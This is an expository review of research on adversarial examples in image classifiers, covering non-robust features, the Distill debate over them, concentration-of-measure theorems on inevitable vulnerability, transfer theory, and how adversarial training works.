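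Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$, which gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and the coordinates are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The two coordinates are equally informative, but the best classifier weights the second ten times as heavily as the first. Its accuracy is 92%, which an adversarial ℓ2 change of 0.2 reduces to about 50%. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an accuracy of 84%, which an attack of the same size reduces to 79%.

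The first classifier's boundary has the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described, but overfitting did not cause it, because the second coordinate does predict the class. Networks trained on separate samples of such data would therefore share the tilt.

### Filtering the training images

If fragile patterns in the data cause the weakness, removing them from the training images should let standard training produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. Let $g(x)$ be the output of its second-to-last layer, from which the network computes its class scores. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they did the following:

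1. They picked another training image at random as a starting point.
2. They adjusted its pixels by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$, where $x_r$ is the image being adjusted.
3. They gave the finished image $x_r$ the label of $x$.

The finished image produces nearly the same features in the robust network as $x$ does. Its other features should come from the starting image, which was chosen without regard to the label, so they should not help predict the label. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset using a standard network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each dataset with standard training and tested them on ordinary images.

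| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images filtered by standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images filtered by robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The training images alone therefore made a large difference to robustness. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps did little further damage, so the robustness was probably not due to weak testing.

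Training on the filtered images still gave much less robustness than adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences between ordinary test images and the filtered ones. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 was 77.3% on the filtered training images, 62.5% on new filtered images and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

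*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason, reporting that the filtered images still contain non-robust features. The method assumes that matching the robust network's features leaves all other features unchanged, which is not guaranteed. In the paper's replication, a network trained on filtered images kept only 2.0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. The two sets of results do not conflict, because an ℓ∞ change of that size can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the largest budget in the table. But standard training on the filtered images is clearly not safe.

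### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether perturbations contain patterns that help to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network and chose a target class for every training image. They altered each image with 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign it the target class, keeping the result within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the original. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. To a person, it looks like an unaltered photograph with the wrong label. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

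They built two versions of the dataset. In the random-label set, each image's target was a random class. In the shifted-label set, the target was the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet subset (9 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
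| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The shifted-label result is stronger evidence, because a network that learned from what people can see would call clean dogs "frog" and score close to zero. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the network instead gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class 16.2% of the time. To recognise clean frogs, it had to learn something from dogs perturbed towards "frog" that also occurs in real frogs.

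When an adversarially trained network generated the perturbations instead, the new network predicted the true class 5.8% of the time and the shifted class 65.5%. Small perturbations made on a robust network therefore contained little that helped classify clean images.

These results suggest that adversarial examples exploit more than chance patterns in one training set, since such patterns would not help to classify new images.

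Ilyas and colleagues tested the link with transfer by training five architectures on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled standard networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the shifted-label set were also easier to fool, as expected if both results depend on sharing the ResNet-50's non-robust features. The same pattern held for targeted attacks. But five architectures are a small sample, and the experiment did not vary the shared features directly.

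### Leakage and distillation

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with replies, in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Two of the comments offered other explanations for why learning from wrong labels worked.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that small perturbations can also carry faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. The attacker can't reverse its sign, so the feature is robust. Relabelling the images at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves each image's value slightly towards that of its new label. A network can learn this weak correlation and apply it to clean images, where the feature has its full value.

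Goh measured the leakage with ten linear features that he could prove to be robust. A linear classifier trained on these features in the random-label set reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. This is a lower bound on the leakage, since a more complex model might extract more. On the shifted-label set, the same method scored 6.8%, below chance, so leakage does not explain the original result on that set.

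Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

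Wallace concluded that both his experiments and the original one are forms of distillation, in which a new model learns an old model's behaviour from its answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this restated their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass a "frog" because green backgrounds are common in images of frogs, and a second network could then learn the same useful association. If the distilled features had not helped with clean images, the new classifier would have performed poorly.

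The reply is persuasive about the wrong-label results, but neither account specifies how the first network represents the knowledge it passes on. Gorton and Lewis, for instance, explain the same transfer by superposition.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

A third comment, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), tested whether all adversarial examples rely on useful features. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, which may add real traces of that class, such as more blue when the target is an aeroplane. Nakkiran suppressed such traces with ten extra networks $f_i$, trained in the same way as the target network $f$ from different random starting weights. His attack minimises

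$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the true one. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network into giving the target class, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both attacks, also using an ℓ2 budget of 2.5:

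| Attack used to make the training set | Gave the true class | Gave the shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on his examples learned the visible content of the images and almost nothing useful from the perturbations. Adversarial examples without useful features therefore exist within ordinary perturbation budgets, although PGD does not usually find them.

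He also constructed a task whose data contain no non-robust features on any reasonable definition. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its classification of almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so the cause was overfitting to the wrong labels.

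Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. Their claim was that fixing bugs, for example by reducing overfitting, will not remove the vulnerability while classifiers still rely on useful but fragile features. They had not meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the data set alone produces them, since some architectures may never learn its non-robust features. They also counted the fact that Nakkiran's examples didn't transfer as support for their account of transfer, and his data set fell on the same trend line as the five architectures.

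Their argument that networks learn non-robust features rather than robust ones is weaker. They cited the 43.7% and 16.2% from their own shifted-label set. But in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version with ordinary PGD, the network gave the shifted class more often than the true one. The preference therefore depends on how the perturbations are made and how large they are.

Nakkiran also noted that, given the wrong-label result, the same perturbations could sabotage a correctly labelled training set. Because the labels are symmetric, someone who imperceptibly altered every CIFAR-10 training image could make the resulting network give a chosen wrong class about 43.7% of the time.

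### How often attacks use useful features

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of adversarial example contributes to ordinary attacks. They trained four more networks like the one under attack, differing only in their random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. They measured how far a perturbation moved this average, relative to the usual distance between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 suggests that the attack changed features that all the networks use, while a value near 0 suggests that it exploited a weakness specific to one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

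A separate test supports the distinction. Attacked CIFAR-10 images were randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and changed in colour, as in training. Ordinary PGD examples at a budget of 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method to avoid transfer kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

In standard networks, many successful attacks with small budgets exploited bugs, while most attacks with larger budgets changed shared features. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that minimal perturbations rarely transferred and enlarged ones often did, though overshooting a nearby boundary would also make enlarged perturbations transfer more often. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs at small budgets, and their features changed substantially only at a budget of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10.

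Crawford and colleagues also report that sharpness-aware minimisation protects mainly against bugs. This may be why the transformer trained with it in Shao and colleagues' comparison did well at very small budgets but lost its advantage at larger ones.

The measure is based on the assumption that whatever similar networks share is a feature of the data. But networks of one architecture could share a quirk of that architecture, which the measure would count as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum, and warn that the assumption may fail where training runs give very different results.

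Tests suggest that medical images, like everyday photographs, contain useful non-robust features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five data sets, including tissue slides and chest X-rays, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They used only random labels, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh identified. The images were also only 32 pixels square, and all the networks were convolutional.

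Mouton and colleagues also found that the patterns generalise poorly when image quality changes. On tissue slides with added blur, noise and similar damage, a standard network's accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 45.8% for an adversarially trained one. Non-robust features can therefore help a network classify images like those in its training set but mislead it on other images.

### Are the two kinds of feature separate?

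The wrong-label experiment does not show what non-robust features are. They could be artefacts of a data set, unrelated to anything a person would recognise, or small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which is much easier to alter than the shape of the whole dog. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, describe the second kind as entangled with robust features.

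One test for entanglement between robust and non-robust features combined the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks first trained on random-label and shifted-label sets, so they had to rely on non-robust features. They then classified images filtered through an adversarially trained network, which should have kept only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were independent, the networks should have done no better than chance.

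With filters trained at ℓ2 budgets from 1/16 to 1, the random-label network scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10. The shifted-label network, which controls for leakage, scored 11% to 14%, barely above chance (10%). The evidence is stronger on the nine-class ImageNet subset, where the shifted-label network scored 22% to 24% and chance is 11%.

Crawford and colleagues found that filtered images keep some non-robust features. This weakens this evidence, because the networks may have relied on those remaining features. Entanglement is plausible, but the test depends on separating robust from non-robust features more cleanly than the filter seems to.

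Springer and colleagues also asked which features different networks share. A standard network correctly classified 58.3% of images filtered by another standard network, and 79.9% of images filtered by a network adversarially trained at a budget of 1/16. They infer that slightly robust networks learn features that other networks also use. This would explain why slightly robust surrogates make adversarial examples that transfer better, especially in targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks on standard networks, the benefit was small, peaked at a training budget of about 1/16, and then declined as the surrogate became more robust.

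### Transfer and the shape of the data

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, treat the shared information as geometric. Like Tanay and Griffin, they assume that natural images lie on a surface $M$ with far fewer dimensions than the input space. In their manifold attack model, a two-class classifier is a product, $f(x) = f_b(x)\,\phi(x)$. The first factor, $f_b$, is positive or negative depending on which class's region is closer. The second depends on how far $x$ is from the surface:

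$$\phi(x) = \frac{r - d(x, M)}{r + d(x, M)},$$

where $d(x,M)$ is that distance and $r$ is a constant. On the surface, φ equals 1 and does not affect the answer. Beyond distance $r$ it is negative and reverses the answer, so an attacker can succeed by moving an image off the surface without bringing it closer to the other class.

If two classifiers have the same φ, their predictions reverse at the same distance, and adversarial examples made for one fool the other. Chen and Liu prove that this holds for any image in the regions from which the surrogate learned its classes, even if it mislabels some of those regions. This could explain why attackers succeed with inaccurate surrogates.

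The surface's curvature limits the attack. Where $M$ curves tightly, moving an image away from one part of the surface can bring it closer to another, so there may be no nearby point at distance $r$ from the whole surface. Chen and Liu prove that every image has an adversarial example off the surface if $r$ is smaller than a constant determined by the surface's shape. An attack may fail where the surface bends too sharply to meet this condition, and they suggest this as a reason for low transfer rates.

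The theory gives a precise account of transfer, but its main transfer theorem assumes much of what needs explaining, namely that both classifiers have learned the same φ. With a different choice of φ, many adversarial examples provably do not transfer. The version for ReLU networks guarantees only that the attack leaves the target classifier with little confidence in its original answer, not that the answer changes.

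### What other causes have to explain

The shifted-label experiment is the best evidence that useful non-robust features exist and that attacks on standard networks exploit them, but it does not show that every fragile classifier relies on them. Nakkiran's black and white squares show that overfitting alone can make a classifier fragile, and Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that blind spots of individual networks matter most when the budget is small. The experiments used neural networks, so they do not show whether non-robust features explain the fragility of decision trees or support vector machines.

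We can't tell from the formal definition how much of the vulnerability comes from the data. Nakkiran objects that, for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural inputs and differs only on altered ones, so every data set has non-robust features by definition. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) notes that a feature can also meet the definition by combining a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but point out that such features would not produce the shifted-label result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the altered images would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class.

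## Must every classifier be vulnerable?

Several theorems from 2018 prove that, for any classifier, most inputs are close to a misclassified one if the inputs are distributed in certain ways. Real images don't seem to be distributed in those ways at the scale of the usual perturbation budgets, so the theorems don't show that vulnerability is unavoidable.

### Concentration of measure

The simplest case is a normal distribution in many dimensions. If each coordinate of a point in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the point's distance from the origin is almost always close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. Suppose a classifier errs on a region $E$ that holds 1% of the probability.

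The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool in Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi's *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), limits how far away such a region can be. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. Then

$$P(E) = \Phi(a) \quad \text{implies} \quad P(\text{within distance } \eta \text{ of } E) \ge \Phi(a + \eta).$$

A probability of 1% corresponds to $a = -2.33$. Setting η to 2.33 gives Φ(0) = 1/2, so at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error. That distance is about 4% of a typical point's length. At least 99% of points lie within 4.65 of an error.

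The error region farthest from most points is a half-space, such as all points whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33. Half of all points have a positive first coordinate, and increasing it by at most 2.33 moves them into this region. A random step of length 2.33 typically changes the first coordinate by only about 0.04, so random noise rarely causes an error.

The distance of 2.33 doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. It is more than twice a point's typical distance from the centre in one dimension, but a tiny fraction of it in 3,072 dimensions. In high dimensions, almost every point is therefore relatively close to any set that holds at least half of the probability, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure.

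### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on an artificial task. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The researchers proved that if a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, with $p$ at least one half but below 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

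$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. At 99% accuracy this is about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

They then trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. A version of PGD that kept each point on its own sphere, and so in its true class, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs. Whenever they could measure a network's error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate. On this task, the networks could therefore become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

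### Cubes and other concentrated spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every concentrated distribution. The proof enlarges the error region twice, first until it covers half of the probability and then until it covers almost all of it. An attacker can therefore raise the error rate from, for example, 1% to nearly 100%.

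How far the attacker must move an input depends on the space. If an input consists of $n$ independent parts, changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them is enough. The theorem assumes that test inputs come from a concentrated distribution and that the classifier's error rate is not vanishingly small. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs come from such a distribution.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked with images as points in the cube of valid pixel values. They assume that the classifier labels every point in the cube, and they take a class to which it assigns at most half of the volume. Let $U_c$ be the highest density of that class's images, where a density of 1 everywhere means that they are spread evenly, like random static. With probability at least

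$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

the classifier either mislabels a random image of the class or changes its answer somewhere within an ℓ2 distance of ε. For random static, an ε of 1 already gives more than 99.9%.

The result is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. The same formula applies, but it gives no guarantee at a budget of 8/255, even for random static. Shafahi and colleagues give a sharper version, but it helps only if the classifier assigns the class a small share of the cube.

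### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs look nothing like random static, so Fawzi and colleagues made a more realistic assumption. They suppose that a generator $g$ produces every image from a list $z$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, as many image-generating networks do. They also suppose that $g$ is smooth. In the simplest version, a change of a given length in $z$ changes the image by at most $L$ times as much. An attacker who moves $z$ by η/L then moves the image by at most η, and the Gaussian inequality applies to $z$. If no class has more than half of the probability, then

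$$P(\text{a change of size at most } \eta \text{ alters the answer}) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

At η = 2L, this is 83%. Suppose $L$ is 1 and images have the same average length as $z$, about $\sqrt{d}$. A change of 2 is then 20% of an image's average length when $z$ has 100 numbers, and 2% when it has 10,000.

The changed image in this argument is also one that the generator can produce. Attackers can use any image, but Fawzi and colleagues show that this need not help them much. A classifier can first replace each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. Fooling it then takes a change at least half as large as the smallest change that would work if attackers could use only generated images.

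They also prove that some perturbations must transfer. Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and that each class's probability plus δ is at most one half. The probability that a single change of size η alters both answers is then at least the bound above minus 2δ. For two classifiers that disagree on 5% of images, this probability is at least 73% at η = 2L. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two will give the same wrong answer or that an attack on one will find the shared change, so it is compatible with the low transfer rates of targeted attacks and of attacks between transformers and convolutional networks.

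The bound counts any change of answer, even when the new answer is correct, so it also applies to people and to the true classes. If photographs came from a very smooth generator with very many dimensions, small changes would turn a photograph of a cat into one that really shows a dog. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands small changes, no such generator can describe natural images.

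Current networks are far less robust than the theorem allows. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10 whose $z$ has 100 numbers, the theorem implies that changes of at most 10% of the typical image length can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Fawzi and colleagues' attacks needed changes of only 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier about 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network.

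### Do real images meet the assumptions?

The cube theorem depends heavily on $U_c$. If each pixel value in a class stays within one half of its range, $U_c$ is $2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, which is enough to change every pixel value by a third of its range. Real photographs are probably concentrated in a much smaller part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If they lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, $U_c$ is infinite and the theorem does not directly apply to them.

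Shafahi and colleagues also argue that having many dimensions doesn't in itself make classifiers vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles an image's ℓ2 length, and they proved that it also exactly doubles the change needed to fool every possible classifier. They compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost as many values. Networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers $U_c$.

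Gilmer and colleagues checked whether their sphere theorem could have a counterpart for MNIST. They chose a half-space that contained 1% of the digits, with its boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. A theorem that covers every possible error region therefore can't explain why the network's errors are so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

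A more direct approach is to measure how far apart the classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) looked for the closest pairs of images with different labels in four data sets, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. The data sets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which is a subset of ImageNet classes.

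| Data set | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Every distance is more than twice the budget, so the permitted changes around two images of different classes never overlap. For MNIST, this is true even at the larger budget of 0.3.

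Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least $2r$ apart. For two classes, let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the sets of all possible images of each class, and classify by the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r}.$$

An image in $X^+$ is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the other, so its score is at least 1. Moving it by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so the score falls by less than 1 and stays positive. If the CIFAR-10 classes are 0.212 apart, this classifier withstands any change below 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

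The measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem. They cover only samples, and a larger sample would probably contain closer pairs. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 also requires only one pixel value to differ by that much, which is true of almost any two unrelated photographs. Shuffling the labels at random would probably leave most of the separation intact, so the separation is weak evidence about whether a classifier can learn the classes. Without the full sets $X^+$ and $X^-$, the construction becomes a form of nearest-neighbour classification, which recognises objects in colour photographs poorly.

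Even so, the measurements are hard to reconcile with strong concentration. If the CIFAR-10 classes are split into two groups of five, each group has half of the images. In a strongly concentrated space, almost every image would then have a close neighbour in the other group, but no image in the training set is within 0.212 of the other group. Concentration within a single class is still possible, and it was enough to make imperfect networks vulnerable on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, whose classes are also well separated.

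### How many parameters a smooth classifier needs

The function $f$ in Yang and colleagues' proof is robust because it changes slowly. Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), asked how large a model must be to fit its training data with such a function. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. For $n$ training examples with $d$ values each and a model with $p$ parameters, they prove that

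$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and inputs have a typical length of 1. Roughly $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ labels, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$, or $d$ times as many. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million.

Concentration of measure also explains this result. The theorem assumes that the inputs are concentrated, that the labels contain some random noise, and that the model fits the labels closely enough to match some of that noise. On concentrated inputs, a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before anyone sees the labels, takes almost all of its values within about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of their average, so it can hardly follow the noise. The probability that it matches the noise in $n$ labels is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly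 $e^p$ substantially different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which gives the formula.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is consistent with this count, since it stores $n$ images of $d$ values each. But 154 million isn't a precise threshold for CIFAR-10, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants and photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so a model with enough parameters can still be fragile.

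### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli give a more recent geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint from March 2026. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels by gradient steps until the network's confidence exceeds 90%.

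They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 and about 20. CLIP, which matches images to text, gave similarly high values, even for a caption of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a set filling so much of the input space must pass close to every image.

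Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and their perceptual manifolds were farther from random noise. Samples from the most robust networks were sometimes recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, but only for classes with low ratios. They conclude that robustness requires shrinking the manifolds to about the dimension of human concepts, and that even the best networks are far from this.

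The correlation is clear, but the method of sampling the manifold may produce part of it. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which varies about equally in all directions. A ratio near 3,072 may then be largely another sign of fragility rather than its cause. The 90% threshold also affects the networks differently, because robust networks usually give correctly classified test images only 60% to 70% confidence, while standard networks often exceed 95%.

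None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension, so the study can't show that lowering it would make a network robust, or that robustness requires it. A better test would reduce the dimension directly, without training on attacks, and measure robust accuracy.

### A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to find

A boundary halfway between Gilmer and colleagues' spheres gives a robust classifier, with no errors and a margin of 0.15 on each side. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a classifier, because it applies only to classifiers that make some errors. But training won't necessarily find this boundary.

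They examined it with a small network that squares its hidden units. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The boundary is perfect only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. The network learned a perfect boundary when it had a constant supply of new training points. When it was trained on a fixed set of a million points, more than half of the coefficients ended up outside that range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. The errors in the coefficients average out for a typical point, but an attacker can move the point in the directions where the coefficients are most wrong. When the researchers started from a perfect boundary, further training lowered the average loss but created adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

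*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a more extreme case, a family of artificial tasks with three properties:

- every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy;
- one learning algorithm finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every task;
- every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

In each task, the sign of one coordinate gives the label, but a small change can flip that sign. The other coordinates also determine the label, through a rule that withstands small changes but differs from task to task. A learner can therefore be accurate by using the fragile coordinate, but the training examples contain too little information for it to learn the robust rule.

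*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) shows that for any learning algorithm that uses a number of examples polynomial in the size of the problem, there is a rule the algorithm can't learn robustly. Other theorems, listed in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), show that robust learning can require many more examples or more computation than ordinary learning.

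All of these are worst cases, and photographs may be easier. Human vision is the best evidence that a robust classifier for photographs exists, since people recognise objects accurately and small perturbations affect them only slightly. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods they tested, including adversarial training, did much better on training images than on test images. This suggests that the main difficulty with photographs is learning a robust classifier from the available data.

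## How does adversarial training move the decision boundary?

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. It minimises the loss at the worst point within the perturbation budget around each image, so the boundary has to stay outside a box around that image. Standard training minimises the loss only at the image itself, so the boundary can pass very close to an image as long as the loss there is low. In a simple linear example, switching to adversarial training turns the boundary by almost a right angle. In deep networks, researchers have measured wider margins, a flatter loss surface and input gradients that point towards other classes.

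### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a minimum over the parameters θ of a maximum over the permitted changes δ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training against that attack. If training brought the worst-case loss close to zero, hardly any image would have a permitted change that fooled the network, whatever the attack method.

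Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget and run K steps of PGD from there, using the network's current parameters.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, and update the parameters to lower it.

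Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, with a budget of 0.3. They ran PGD only once each time an image came up, because the image would get a new random starting point the next time. Adversarial training has to repeat the attack at every training step, since a perturbation that fooled an earlier version of the network may not fool the current one. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in standard training, which later methods try to reduce.

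### Why training can use the gradient at the worst input

Step 4 treats the attacked images as constants, but the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. It is not obvious that ignoring this dependence gives the correct gradient.

A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 justifies the shortcut under certain conditions. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the loss under the worst perturbation, and suppose that a single perturbation $\delta^*$ achieves it. If the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, then

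$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

Near the current parameters, the worst-case loss almost equals the loss at $\delta^*$. A small change in θ may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but $\delta^*$ already maximised the loss before the change, so switching to the new perturbation raises the loss very little.

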